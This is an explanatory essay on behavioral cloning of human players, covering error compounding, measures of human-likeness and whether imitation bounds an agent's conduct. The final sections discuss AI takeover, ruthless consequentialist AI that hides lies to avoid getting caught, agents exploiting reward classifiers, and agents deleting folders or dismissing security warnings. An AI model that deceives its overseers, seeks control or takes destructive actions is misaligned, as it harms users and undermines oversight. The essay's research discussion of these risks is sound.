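The mixture includes people's bad conduct as well as their skills. Baker and colleagues considered whether players might use blocks to write offensive messages. They saw no attempts in the contractor videos they watched, and they expected such messages to be too rare in the web videos for the policy to reproduce them. They also warned that imitating inappropriate behavior would become more of a concern as the method spread beyond Minecraft.

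Behavior that is rare overall can still be likely in a particular situation. Suppose one player in a thousand burns down villages, and such players are 500 times as likely as others to stand beside a village with a tool for lighting fires. When the agent is in that position, those players' weight in the mixture rises from 0.1 percent to about 33 percent. An average over many ordinary games would hardly reveal this, so developers would have to test such situations directly.

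Lowering the temperature makes the model take the action most people choose in a situation more often, and rare actions less often. If 60 percent of people dismiss a security warning without reading it, a faithful clone does so 60 percent of the time, but at a temperature of 0.1 this rises to 98 percent.

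## What happens when the agent leaves the situations people recorded?

An agent with a cloned policy has learned from situations that people got into. When it plays, its own actions determine what it sees next, and one clumsy move can take it somewhere that few players went, such as the bottom of a flooded pit with no blocks left to climb on. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this difference between the situations in training and those in play. The agent has seen little that would help it in the pit, so it is more likely to make another mistake there. Mistakes can build up in this way, called compounding error, as each one takes the agent further from the recordings.

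### How one error can become thousands

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how quickly the mistakes can add up. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is in the demonstrator's situations. Each wrong action costs one point, and a game lasts T steps. In the worst case, the agent never gets back on track after its first error, so a first error at step t costs T − t + 1 points. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up these possibilities to get the expected cost:

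εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + ε(1 − ε)²(T − 2) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1).

Replacing every factor of (1 − ε) with 1 can only make the sum larger, and it then equals εT(T + 1)/2, so the cost is at most of order εT². The cost also can't exceed T, since the game has only T steps.

The loss grows much more slowly if errors are easy to correct. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the total loss is at most uεT, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. However, ε now has to be the error rate in the situations that the agent itself reaches, including the pit. Tests on held-out recordings don't measure that rate, because those recordings contain only situations that the demonstrators reached.

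VPT's test games lasted an hour, or 72,000 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000 steps, the agent would make about 7 errors per game. If it lost 100 steps, or five seconds, to each error, it would lose 720 steps, or 1 percent of the game. The quadratic bound, εT², is 518,400 steps, about seven times the length of the game, so it is uninformative for such an agent. Even the exact worst-case sum is about 62,000 steps, because the first error comes after about eight minutes on average and every later step is counted as lost. The quadratic bound is smaller than the length of the game only when the agent averages fewer than one error an hour.

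Vodrahalli's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) describe a game in which errors do compound this badly. There are two buttons, 0 and 1. The correct button stays the same as in the previous round when the screen shows a 0 and switches when it shows a 1. An expert who never slips will have pressed the correct button in the previous round, so a policy trained on the expert's games learns to go by the last button it pressed. After one slip, all its presses are wrong until a second slip corrects it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for this kind of problem gives about 33,500 mistakes in 72,000 rounds from only about 7 slips.

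Minecraft is more forgiving. Jumping a twentieth of a second late rarely matters, and a competent player can climb out of most pits. Even death didn't end the game in VPT's tests. The agent dropped all its items and started again near its original starting point. But nobody has measured ε or u for such an agent, and it isn't clear what would count as an error when people do different things in the same situation. We can use the bounds to understand how the problem arises, but not to predict how well a particular agent will play.

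### Asking the demonstrator for help

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers first clone the demonstrator as usual, then let the policy play. The demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The developers add these answers to the original recordings, train a new policy on all the data and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the training data include the flooded pit and the demonstrator's way out of it. In theory, the cost of the best resulting policy grows in proportion to uεT, plus a constant, though the number of rounds may have to grow with the length of the task. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program that could answer any number of questions.

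Archived video doesn't show what a person would do in these new situations. Developers could pay contractors to say what they would do, but this is harder than playing. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the person has to give split-second commands without being in control, so they can't adjust to the effect of the last one. The contractors may also behave differently from the people in the videos.

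Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can question the demonstrator at any time does no better than one that learns from recordings alone, because it can still end up in situations it has never asked about. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that, even with a demonstrator available, the gap between the agent's performance and the demonstrator's can still grow with the square of the task's length (T²) when an early mistake spoils the rest of the task. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file gains little from learning what the demonstrator would do next.

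### When longer tasks don't make cloning worse

The classic analysis counts how often the policy's choice differs from the demonstrator's. VPT is instead trained with log loss, the negative log probability of the recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a much better guarantee for this loss. The sum of the log probabilities over a recording measures how well the policy predicts the whole recording, so training on it in effect limits the chance that the policy will depart from the demonstrator at any point in a game, however long the game is.

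If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy's expected shortfall in reward is at most of order R log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward a game can give, n is the number of recorded games and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the game doesn't appear in the formula, but if every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also trained policies to imitate RL agents in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider. Relative to the total reward available, the imitators did no worse in longer episodes.

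The guarantee depends on assumptions that VPT doesn't fully meet. The network must use the same parameters at every step, as VPT's does, so that each step of a recording helps it with all the others. It must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. VPT's policy receives only 128 by 128 pixel images and no sound, so it can't reproduce the behavior of a player who reads small text or listens for zombies. The demonstrator also has to be consistent. Foster and colleagues show that if the demonstrator's choices are partly random and every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the game's length, unless errors are easy to correct.

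Spencer and colleagues had already argued that cloning works well when the network can represent the demonstrator. They found that plain cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks of the time, and took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy to reveal compounding errors.

They also consider demonstrators that the network can't represent exactly, where the result depends on how often the demonstrators were in the situations the agent reaches. If no situation is more than C times as common for the agent as for the demonstrators, the agent loses at most the smaller of CuεT and εT² steps. With C = 10 and the earlier figures for Minecraft, that limit is 7,200 steps, or 10 percent of the game. This is a reason to keep videos of bad players. Beginners fall into flooded pits that an expert may never fall into, and their videos show how they got out.

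### Why small errors in movement can grow exponentially

A policy that presses keys can do exactly what the demonstrator did, but one that steers a robot arm will almost always be off by at least a fraction of a millimeter, so the share of steps with an error is not very informative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation of 0.001 millimeters grew by 5 percent at each step, it would reach 0.13 millimeters after 100 steps and 17 millimeters after 200.

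The result is surprising because it applies even to stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away on its own. It also assumes a demonstrator whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and contain no randomness. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each has its own demonstrator, and the corrections that keep one system steady destabilize the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. Any smooth policy that imitates them will make errors grow in at least one of the systems. If the systems can be unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

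The theorem concerns specially constructed systems. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, which also had continuous actions, the imitators did no worse over longer episodes. The theorem doesn't apply directly to VPT, which picks mouse movements at random from a fixed set of ranges. The theorem is more relevant to robots trained on human video, because their final policies usually output continuous movements.

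### Copying the last action

Collecting a log in Minecraft takes 60 attack actions in a row. The rule "do what you did last" predicts 59 of them correctly, but it would never make an agent start chopping. The rule is accurate in training because the last action is always the demonstrator's. When the agent plays, it repeats its own last action instead, so once it stops, it stays still.

Spencer and colleagues describe the same problem in a self-driving car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so a cloned policy learns to rely on its last action and gives too little weight to the light. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Several groups working on self-driving cars have reported this behavior.

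De Haan and colleagues (2019) described this as causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of its cause. One sign is that adding a history of past actions to the policy's input improves its predictions on recordings but makes it drive worse. Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. In the tests they examined, the policy could see everything that influenced the demonstrator, so cloning would have found the right rule with enough varied data and a flexible enough network. They regard the failure as covariate shift made worse by feedback from the agent's own actions. Both groups accept that more recordings won't help if the real cause is missing from them, as when a player turns around because of a sound that wasn't recorded.

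VPT's policy doesn't receive its past actions directly, but the video frames can reveal them. The character's hand swings during an attack, and a still view suggests that the player has just been idle. The early version may have been idle so often partly because it copied its previous actions, although Baker and colleagues didn't test this. FDM-1, the computer-use model from Standard Intelligence, does receive its past actions, which makes copying them easier.

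### Problems that come with video

Pseudo-labels add another source of compounding error. Suppose a player on a narrow ledge steps right, but the IDM labels it a step left. The next frame shows the player still safely on the ledge. An agent that follows the label falls off, and the video never shows what to do after the fall.

Web videos also look different from the game the agent plays. Baker and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by using a brightness setting common in online videos instead of the game's default. The remaining difference may be one reason the policy got worse at predicting the contractors' recordings as training went on. Those recordings came from the same version of the game as the agent's tests.

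Comparing models of three sizes gave a clue to the cause. The largest, with half a billion parameters, was the best at predicting actions in web videos and the worst at predicting the contractors' actions. The smallest, with 71 million, showed the opposite pattern and played best without further training. It made a few wooden tools, which the largest model did not. After all three had trained on the contractors' house-building recordings, the order reversed, and the largest model played best.

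Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger models had focused too much on visual quirks of web video, so they did worse when the picture changed. In their view, a little training on footage from the right game let these models adjust and use their greater knowledge of Minecraft. All three models also quickly got better at predicting a separate set of contractor recordings, and the largest was now the best at that too, which supports this explanation. Baker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. The largest model had also made 30 passes through the web videos and the others only 15, so size wasn't the only difference. Still, the results suggest that a test without further training can underestimate what a model has learned, because it also measures how well the model handles an unfamiliar picture.

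Memory is another limitation. Standard Intelligence puts VPT's context at six seconds, although its network can also use some stored results from earlier in the game. If an agent hid a chest ten minutes ago and no longer has it in context, it has to guess where the chest is, while a person would remember. A wrong guess leads the agent to act differently from the person. FDM-1's much longer context reduces this problem.

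Delays cause errors even when the policy is accurate. In a recording, each action is paired with the frame at that moment. A deployed agent has to receive the frame, compute an action and send it back, and the screen may have changed by then. If a cursor moves 20 pixels per frame and the agent's commands arrive three frames late, the cursor travels 60 pixels too far before it stops. Standard Intelligence notes that FDM-1 was never trained with lag. To reduce the delay, it placed its processors and virtual computers in the same region and tuned the connection between them. The company reports a delay of 11 milliseconds from screen capture to action, about a third of the time between frames. Baker and colleagues avoided the problem by running the game and its display in step, so they could slow the game down if necessary. That isn't possible for an agent that controls an ordinary website or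 a physical robot.

### Reducing the damage

A common remedy in robotics is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before the next observation. With chunks of eight actions, it makes an eighth as many decisions, so errors have fewer chances to affect the next decision. In a stable system, small deviations can also shrink during the chunk.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on the kind of system they had used in their proof. An ordinary cloned policy trained on squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But by the end of the test, doing nothing had kept the system closer to its proper course than any learned policy had. The system was an extreme case, and doing nothing wouldn't accomplish a real task.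 Chunking also makes an agent slower to react, which matters more when fighting a zombie than when chopping a tree.

*ReLAP* tackles compounding error while the latent actions are being learned. Most latent-action models predict each frame from the real frame before it, so an error in one step doesn't affect the next. ReLAP starts with the features of one real frame and then builds each prediction on the last one:

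f̂_{t+1} = F(f̂_t, z_t),

where f̂_t stands for the predicted image features and z_t for the latent action. It does this for four steps of 0.4 seconds each. If the code for reaching toward a cup is slightly wrong, the predictions for grasping and lifting it will also be wrong, and training corrects the earlier code. A vision-language model then learns to predict all four codes from the first image and an instruction, and training also checks whether their combined effect matches the rest of the video. After further training on robot demonstrations, the policy carries out movements in chunks of 0.4 seconds.

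This policy succeeded in 97.9 percent of 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. It succeeded in 70.0 percent of 10,030 trials on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions in ways the policy hadn't trained on, so covariate shift remained a serious problem. These totals don't measure how much the recurrent training helped. ReLAP's training always aims at what happened next in the recorded video. It can make a sequence of movements more consistent, but it doesn't show the robot how to recover after dropping the cup.

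Data that include mistakes and corrections address this more directly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the recordings are sufficiently spread around the demonstrator's usual path and the demonstrator reliably steers back toward it, even if the system isn't stable on its own. Large collections of human video may provide some of this variety by accident, which could be one reason Xiang and colleagues' robot coped relatively well with unfamiliar conditions. Edited tutorials are probably less useful, since presenters tend to cut their mistakes.

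Another option, Spencer and colleagues' ALICE, doesn't require asking a person about the situations the agent reaches. It runs the policy in a simulator to find those situations, then adjusts the training on existing recordings to suit them. This can keep the cost proportional to εT, provided the demonstrators visited all those situations at least occasionally. Minecraft can serve as its own simulator, but most work on a computer involves websites and accounts that are hard to copy.

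Ryu and colleagues' agent generates a video of expert play from its current situation and tries to reproduce it. This is closer to having an expert available to demonstrate at any time, because the video can show how to respond to the agent's own mistakes. But the video model also learned from recordings, so its videos are least reliable in situations unlike those recordings, where the agent most needs help.

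### Stalling, looping and doing the wrong thing well

In an unfamiliar situation, a policy still assigns a probability to every action. Those probabilities depend on which parts of the situation resemble something in its training data.

Sometimes the agent stalls, like the early VPT policy or the car that won't release its brakes. It can also get stuck in a loop. If it leaves a dead end, forgets it and comes back to the same view, it has the same reasons to walk in again. Some randomness in its choices will usually break the loop eventually.

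Other failures look like competent work. For example, VPT's policy made surplus crafting tables after training on the house-building recordings. It carried out the steps skillfully, but they no longer served the purpose they had for the players.

The same could happen on a computer. If people in the recordings nearly always click "OK" in a certain kind of window, an agent may click it just as smoothly when doing so would delete a folder. The error bounds don't distinguish this from a stall, since they measure only how much worse the agent performs when it departs from the demonstrator. But a stalled agent is easy to notice and often harmless, while one competently doing the wrong thing may finish before anyone intervenes. An imitator that asks for help when it is unsure could avoid some of these mistakes. A KL penalty during later RL doesn't protect against them by itself, because here it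 would pull the agent back toward clicking "OK".

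## How human-like is the resulting behavior?

Researchers have judged how human-like an agent is by checking how often it picks the same next action as a person, how closely its behavior over many runs resembles the spread of people's behavior, and whether observers can tell it from a person. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another, so whether an agent that smoothly clicks "OK" in the wrong window counts as human-like depends on the measure used.

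### Predicting the next move in chess

Chess is one of the easiest domains for measuring how often a model picks the same next action as a person. Websites record every move, so nobody has to infer actions from video, and ratings indicate how skilled the players are. The board also shows nearly everything a player needs to know. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the move a person would make rather than the best move. Maia learned from games on the website Lichess, chooses moves without searching ahead, and can imitate players at a chosen skill level.

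The original Maia used a separate network for each level. Nothing in that design keeps neighboring levels consistent, so the network for players rated 1400 might miss a tactic that the networks for 1300 and 1500 both find. *Maia-2* (2024) uses one model for all levels, partly to represent how players improve, and it matched or beat the other models' accuracy at every level. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), which also models how players think about a position, claims a 25 percent improvement over Maia, so some of Maia's errors were probably predictable.

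Accuracy can favor the less human-like of two models. Suppose that in some chess position 50 percent of players castle, 30 percent push a pawn and 20 percent move a knight. A model that always castles matches the next player's move 50 percent of the time, and no model can do better. A model that copies the players' frequencies matches it only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 percent of the time, even though it behaves more like them. The log loss used in behavioral cloning favors the model that copies the frequencies, and it becomes infinite for the model that always castles as soon as a player makes any other move.

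Both scores are measured in situations that people reached, so neither shows how the agent behaves in situations that its own actions lead to. A policy that only repeats the last action can therefore score well and still be useless in play. With unlabeled video, the "next action" is also a prediction from an inverse dynamics model (IDM), so a policy can score well by learning the IDM's mistakes.

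### Comparing the spread of behavior

Researchers can let the agent play many times and compare its results with people's. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount that the results in one set must shift to match the other set. Suppose three people find a cave after 1, 2 and 3 minutes. If the agent takes 2, 3 and 4 minutes, the distance is one minute. If it takes exactly 2 minutes every time, its average matches theirs, but the distance is still two thirds of a minute because its times don't vary as theirs do.

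*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) used such distances to test which kinds of cloned policy reproduce that variety. It illustrates the difficulty with an arcade claw machine, in which a demonstrator grabs one of several toys at random. A policy trained on squared error, like LAPO's, averages these choices and may reach for the gap between two toys.

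A diffusion policy avoids the averaging. During training, Pearce and colleagues mix a recorded action a with random noise z:

a_k = √c_k · a + √(1 − c_k) · z,

where c_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level k rises. A network ε receives the observation o, the noisy action and the noise level, and it learns to recover the noise by minimizing ‖ε(o, a_k, k) − z‖². To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. A starting point near the left toy tends to end up on the left toy, and one near the right toy on the right, so repeated attempts reproduce both choices.

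Pearce and colleagues trained policies on 566 demonstrations by people who used virtual reality equipment to control a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Each person carried out four tasks, such as opening a microwave or turning on a stove, and the recordings contain 25 different task sequences. The table shows results for policies with the same type of network. A lower distance means the policy behaved more like the people.

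| Policy | Runs that completed four tasks | Distance in task sequences | Distance in timing | Distance in positions of the robot and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each joint's movement chosen separately | 34% | 2.54 | 6.13 | 0.51 |
| Squared error | 69% | 1.47 | 5.85 | 0.40 |
| Diffusion | 77% | 1.35 | 4.11 | 0.34 |
| Diffusion with extra refinement steps | 88% | 1.17 | 4.65 | 0.37 |
| Diffusion, most typical of several candidates | 89% | 1.31 | 5.28 | 0.42 |
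| People | 98% | – | – | 0.22 |

The policy that completed the most tasks was less human-like than plain diffusion, which came closer to people's timing and to the range of positions in their recordings. The more successful policy generates several possible actions and takes the one most similar to the rest, which filters out mistakes but also some of the variety in how people work. The distances between the three diffusion policies' task sequences and people's are too close to rank, since each is an average over only three training runs.

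Guidance, a method borrowed from image generation, made a diffusion policy's behavior both less human-like and less successful. It favors actions that are distinctive to the current observation over actions that are common in general. People turned on the bottom burner first in about 10 percent of demonstrations. The policy did so in 7 percent of its runs without guidance and 25 percent with strong guidance, while the share of runs with four completed tasks fell from 63 to 8 percent.

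The researchers also cloned one skilled player of the shooting game Counter-Strike from 45,000 frames, or about 47 minutes of play. Over single steps, the policy closest to the player picked from a list of typical actions and then adjusted its pick. Its distance from the player's actions was 3.8, compared with 4.5 for the best diffusion policy. Over two-second sequences, the diffusion policy was closer, at 44.4 compared with 51.8. Longer sequences contain more numbers that can differ, which may explain part of the increase, but samples of the player's own recordings stayed below 1 at both lengths. The diffusion policy was therefore still far from the player over two seconds, and it scored 24.0 in the game, against the player's 36.5.

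A distance between human and agent behavior covers only the quantities someone chose to compare, such as VPT's rate of making crafting tables. In *BEDD*, a collection of Minecraft recordings and human evaluations, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) suggest others, including game length, the number of steps with a movement key pressed and the number of right-clicks, most of which place blocks. People who build a house make around 180 right-clicks, but an agent could match that figure by scattering 180 blocks across a field. Milani and colleagues warn against training agents to hit such targets. Totals over many games can also hide differences between agents and people. If half of all players spend the game building and the other half exploring, an agent that switches between the two every minute matches the overall split, even though none of the players switches.

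### The Navigation Turing Test

Human judges can notice oddities that nobody thought to measure. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed judges pairs of videos in which a game character runs across a map to a goal. A person controlled the character in one video and an agent in the other, and the judges had to say which was more likely to be human. The researchers tested two agents and recruited 60 judges from their company, Microsoft. Each judge saw six of these pairs, with half the judges seeing one agent and half the other, plus four pairs that compared the two agents.

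Both agents had learned through RL to reach the goal quickly, without imitating anyone. The first received only numbers such as its position and the direction of the goal, while the second also received a low-resolution depth image. When judges compared a person with an agent, they correctly identified the person 77 percent of the time against the first agent and 84 percent against the second. Yet when judges compared the two agents directly, most found the second more human-like. How human-like an agent seemed therefore depended partly on what judges compared it with.

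To avoid recruiting judges for every new version of an agent, Devlin and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell people's runs from agents'. The best classifiers agreed with the judges' majority verdict on 85 percent of the pairs that included a person. But they did poorly at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like, which is what a developer would need to know to make an agent more convincing. The researchers advise against using such a classifier as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

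### How an agent passed without imitating anyone

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with new judges and a third agent. The earlier agents had swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and sometimes moved too slowly, so the researchers penalized the new agent for each of these faults and let it turn by smaller angles. Fifty judges watched each of the old agents and 92 watched the new one, with six pairs per judge. The median judge identified the person in 83 percent of pairs with either old agent, but in only 50 percent with the new one.

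The new agent also learned by RL, from hand-written penalties and without human recordings to imitate. Its success shows that an agent can look human in short clips without having learned what people do, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a behavior prior represents how people behave.

The judges' explanations help show why. Judges most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, whether it seemed to have a goal, and how it responded to its surroundings. Smoothness made up about 40 percent of the reasons for calling a video human-like and 49 percent of those for calling one unlike a person. Judges who were usually right tended to associate smooth movement with people, while less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

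Judges also interpreted the question differently. Milani and colleagues had asked which character moved more like a person in the real world. One judge objected that a jump in the video would hurt a real person, while another thought a bump into a wall looked like a player who had glanced away. Of 53 explanations the researchers checked, 11 were clearly about how people play games, 2 were clearly about how people walk, and the other 40 were unclear. The distinction matters to developers because an agent that tests a game should play like a customer, who may run sideways to dodge fire, while a character meant to seem real should not move that way.

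### How many judgments are enough?

If judges pick out the human in 60 of 100 independent trials, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50.4 to 69.6 percent. This barely rules out guessing, and the judges' true accuracy could be about 70 percent. With 55 correct answers, the interval is about 45 to 65 percent. The agent would then pass a test that only requires the interval to include 50 percent, even though judges might be able to spot it almost two times in three.

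A standard of this kind is easier to meet with fewer judges, because the interval gets wider. A better standard would set a limit in advance, such as 55 percent, and require the whole interval to lie below it. If judges are only guessing, an interval that extends 5 points either way requires nearly 400 trials.

This objection doesn't affect Devlin and colleagues' main finding, since 77 and 84 percent, each from 180 judgments, are well above chance. The pass in Milani and colleagues' later study is less secure. They had 552 judgments, from 92 judges who each saw six pairs, but they tested the median judge's score, which small differences hardly affect. If judges had a 55 percent chance of being right on every pair, more than half of them would get three or fewer out of six, and the median would still be 50 percent.

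Everyone who judged a given agent also saw the same six pairs of videos. Adding judges makes the estimate for those pairs more precise, but it doesn't test the rest of the agent's behavior. Milani and colleagues had recorded 100 runs of each agent, and judges might have recognized the new agent as artificial from a different six.

### Judging agents built on VPT

The BASALT contests used human judges for longer Minecraft tasks that are hard to score automatically. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the first contest, in which teams received four tasks written in ordinary language and could build their agents however they liked. For the second, the organizers provided the VPT models and recordings of people doing the tasks. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen up farm animals, and build a house that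 suited a village, with time limits of 3 to 12 minutes.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports on this second contest. Sixty-five online workers took a quiz on Minecraft, then made 3,049 comparisons, each between videos of two players attempting the same task in the same world. A rating system combined their choices into scores, with zero as the average.

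Two expert players scored 2.43 and 2.17. The organizers' baseline, a VPT model they trained further to imitate recordings of people doing each task, scored −0.32, and a random agent scored −1.35. The judges therefore rated the baseline much better than random play but still clearly below the human players.

These scores measure success, because the judges chose the player who did the task better. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73 with an agent that used VPT to move around and switched to hand-written scripts for jobs such as building walls. The runner-up, UniTeam, scored 0.13. Its agent searched the human recordings for a moment that resembled its current situation and copied the person's actions until the two situations diverged or 128 steps had passed. Its play therefore consisted entirely of actions copied from different people.

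The judges also answered a question about which player seemed more human-like and less like a bot. Milani and colleagues compared the experts with the two best agents, the cloned baseline and the random agent, and no agent did better than the experts on this question or any other. Opinions about human-likeness may have depended partly on whether the player succeeded. One judge wrote that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". Another described a player as "AFK" ("away from keyboard"), which is an ordinary reason for a human player to stand still.

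### What newer evaluations measure

Most later work on agents trained from human recordings reports task success. The tests by Song and colleagues, Magne and colleagues, and Standard Intelligence all do this. An agent that fills in a form in a bizarre order gets full marks on such tests if the finished form is correct.

Yue and colleagues claim "recognizable human-like behavior" for their agent, Pixels2Play, which they intend for uses such as AI teammates and game characters. But their reported results are qualitative examples of competent play in simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS games. Competent play isn't evidence that people would mistake the agent for a human player, or that its habits match those of human players.

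Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (WHAM) generates gameplay sequences. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents it as a tool for game designers to try out ideas. Wen's accompanying video, *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation (Supplementary Video 1)*, highlights the consistency, diversity and persistency of the generated gameplay. Of these, diversity comes closest to measuring human-likeness, but only if the variety resembles that of real players. A model could generate many different sequences that no player would produce, and a designer might still find them welcome.

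Developers could apply Pearce and colleagues' approach to agents that use computers. They could record a few hundred people doing the same task and compare them with the agents on the order of their steps, their pauses, how often they check their work and how often they give up. They could then show judges screen recordings of both.

### From thirty seconds to an hour

In the navigation tests, a skilled agent reaches the goal in about 12 seconds. Suppose that once every ten minutes on average, at random times, an agent does something no person would do. A 30-second clip would have about a 5 percent chance of showing this behavior, while an hour of play would almost certainly show it.

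Some oddities are visible only over a long period. When VPT's policy was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, a 30-second clip would usually have shown one or none, and making one table is normal. Similarly, an agent that has forgotten where it hid a chest looks like any other player walking across a field, and only an observer who saw it hide the chest could tell that something is wrong.

People also get tired, bored or hungry over an hour or more. VPT's policy has no body that tires, it learned from recordings with almost no waiting in them, and its context is too short to show whether it has been playing for ten minutes or ten hours. An agent of this kind could keep up a person's pace for days, and a short clip of its play would look the same at any point. Anyone who relies on an agent being as slow as a person, or stopping as often, needs evidence from sessions at least as long as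 the agent will run.

Watching a recording is also a limited way to test an agent. Milani and colleagues suggest that judges might learn more if they could block the agent's path or change the camera angle. But they note that when earlier tests put judges into the game, some players concentrated on winning and others on spotting the bot, which made the results unreliable.

### Rare and high-stakes conduct

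BASALT came closest to testing for harmful behavior. For the house-building task, judges had to say whether the player had harmed the village, for example by damaging houses, taking animals from their pens or attacking villagers. Milani and colleagues expected the random agent to do badly on everything except avoiding harm. An agent that achieves nothing rarely damages anything, so a low rate of harm is informative only if there is also evidence that the agent can do the task.

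The contest was also too small to detect rare harm. Each agent played each task in ten worlds. An agent that harmed the village in a quarter of its games would still have about a 6 percent chance of doing no harm in all ten. When n independent trials contain no incident, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so developers need about 3,000 trials without an incident to show that an agent does something harmful less than once in a thousand times in a certain situation. If that situation rarely comes up, even thousands of hours of ordinary play won't provide enough trials.

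None of the navigation, BASALT or diffusion experiments gave an agent a high-stakes choice and compared its behavior with that of people facing the same choice. For a computer agent, such a test might involve a security warning during a routine job, a request to delete the only copy of a folder, or a payment to an account whose details have just changed. Developers would have to stage these situations on test machines and record enough people to learn how often they stop, check or ask someone. They would also need to decide in advance whether to hold the agent to what most people do or to what a careful person would do, because if most people dismiss the warning without reading it, an agent that does the same would be human-like but unsafe.

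## Does imitating people limit what an agent will do?

Some AI safety researchers think an agent trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to do something that people don't do. It might carelessly dismiss security warnings without reading them, as many people do, but these researchers wouldn't expect it to empty a stranger's bank account, which very few people would do.

This argument is about limits on an agent's conduct, meaning what it does with its abilities, rather than limits on its skill. A chess model that filters out its demonstrators' blunders can outplay all of them while still choosing moves that most of them would choose. But an unskilled agent may walk off a ledge that every player in its training data avoided.

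### The case for imitation

If an RL agent earns a point per log, training favors whatever collects the most logs, including taking apart villagers' houses. In behavioral cloning, the loss is lowest when the policy takes houses apart exactly as often as the players did. A perfect imitator therefore has no objective to push to extremes, and it gives a low probability to anything its demonstrators rarely do.

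In 2019, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen suggested relying on imitation to keep an AI safe, in a post called *Just Imitate Humans?*. Developers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and audio, and record what they typed in response. They would train a policy on the recordings and freeze it once they were satisfied. Cohen thought the policy would be safe to run if it had enough recordings to train on. He asked whether many copies of it, running much faster than human thought, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

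*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a narrower claim, that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a very bad imitator. This argument doesn't cover harms that people also cause, such as fraud or deleted folders. It also assumes that the agent imitates people well, and VPT's policy imitated players poorly.

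Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic about advanced AI, accepts part of the argument. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) writes that an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two ways. One is consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that achieve its goals, as RL agents and planning programs do. He expects this to produce ruthless behavior by default, so that a rule against lying, for example, turns into a rule against getting caught. The other way is to predict what a skilled person would do and then do it. Byrnes doesn't expect such an AI to be ruthless by default, because the people it imitates aren't.

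Cloning makes actions that people never take unlikely but not impossible, because it does little to reduce probabilities that are already very small. If a policy gives a one-in-a-million probability at each step to something no demonstrator ever does, its average loss rises by only about 0.000001. At twenty steps a second, an agent that always had the opportunity would have about a 7 percent chance of doing it within an hour.

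### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that acts only when it is confident that the demonstrator might do the same. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the models that predicted the action best. The imitator takes a model seriously if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the more plausible ones. It then gives each action a the lowest probability that any of these models gives it:

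p(a) = min π(a | h), over all models π that it takes seriously,

where h is the history so far. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

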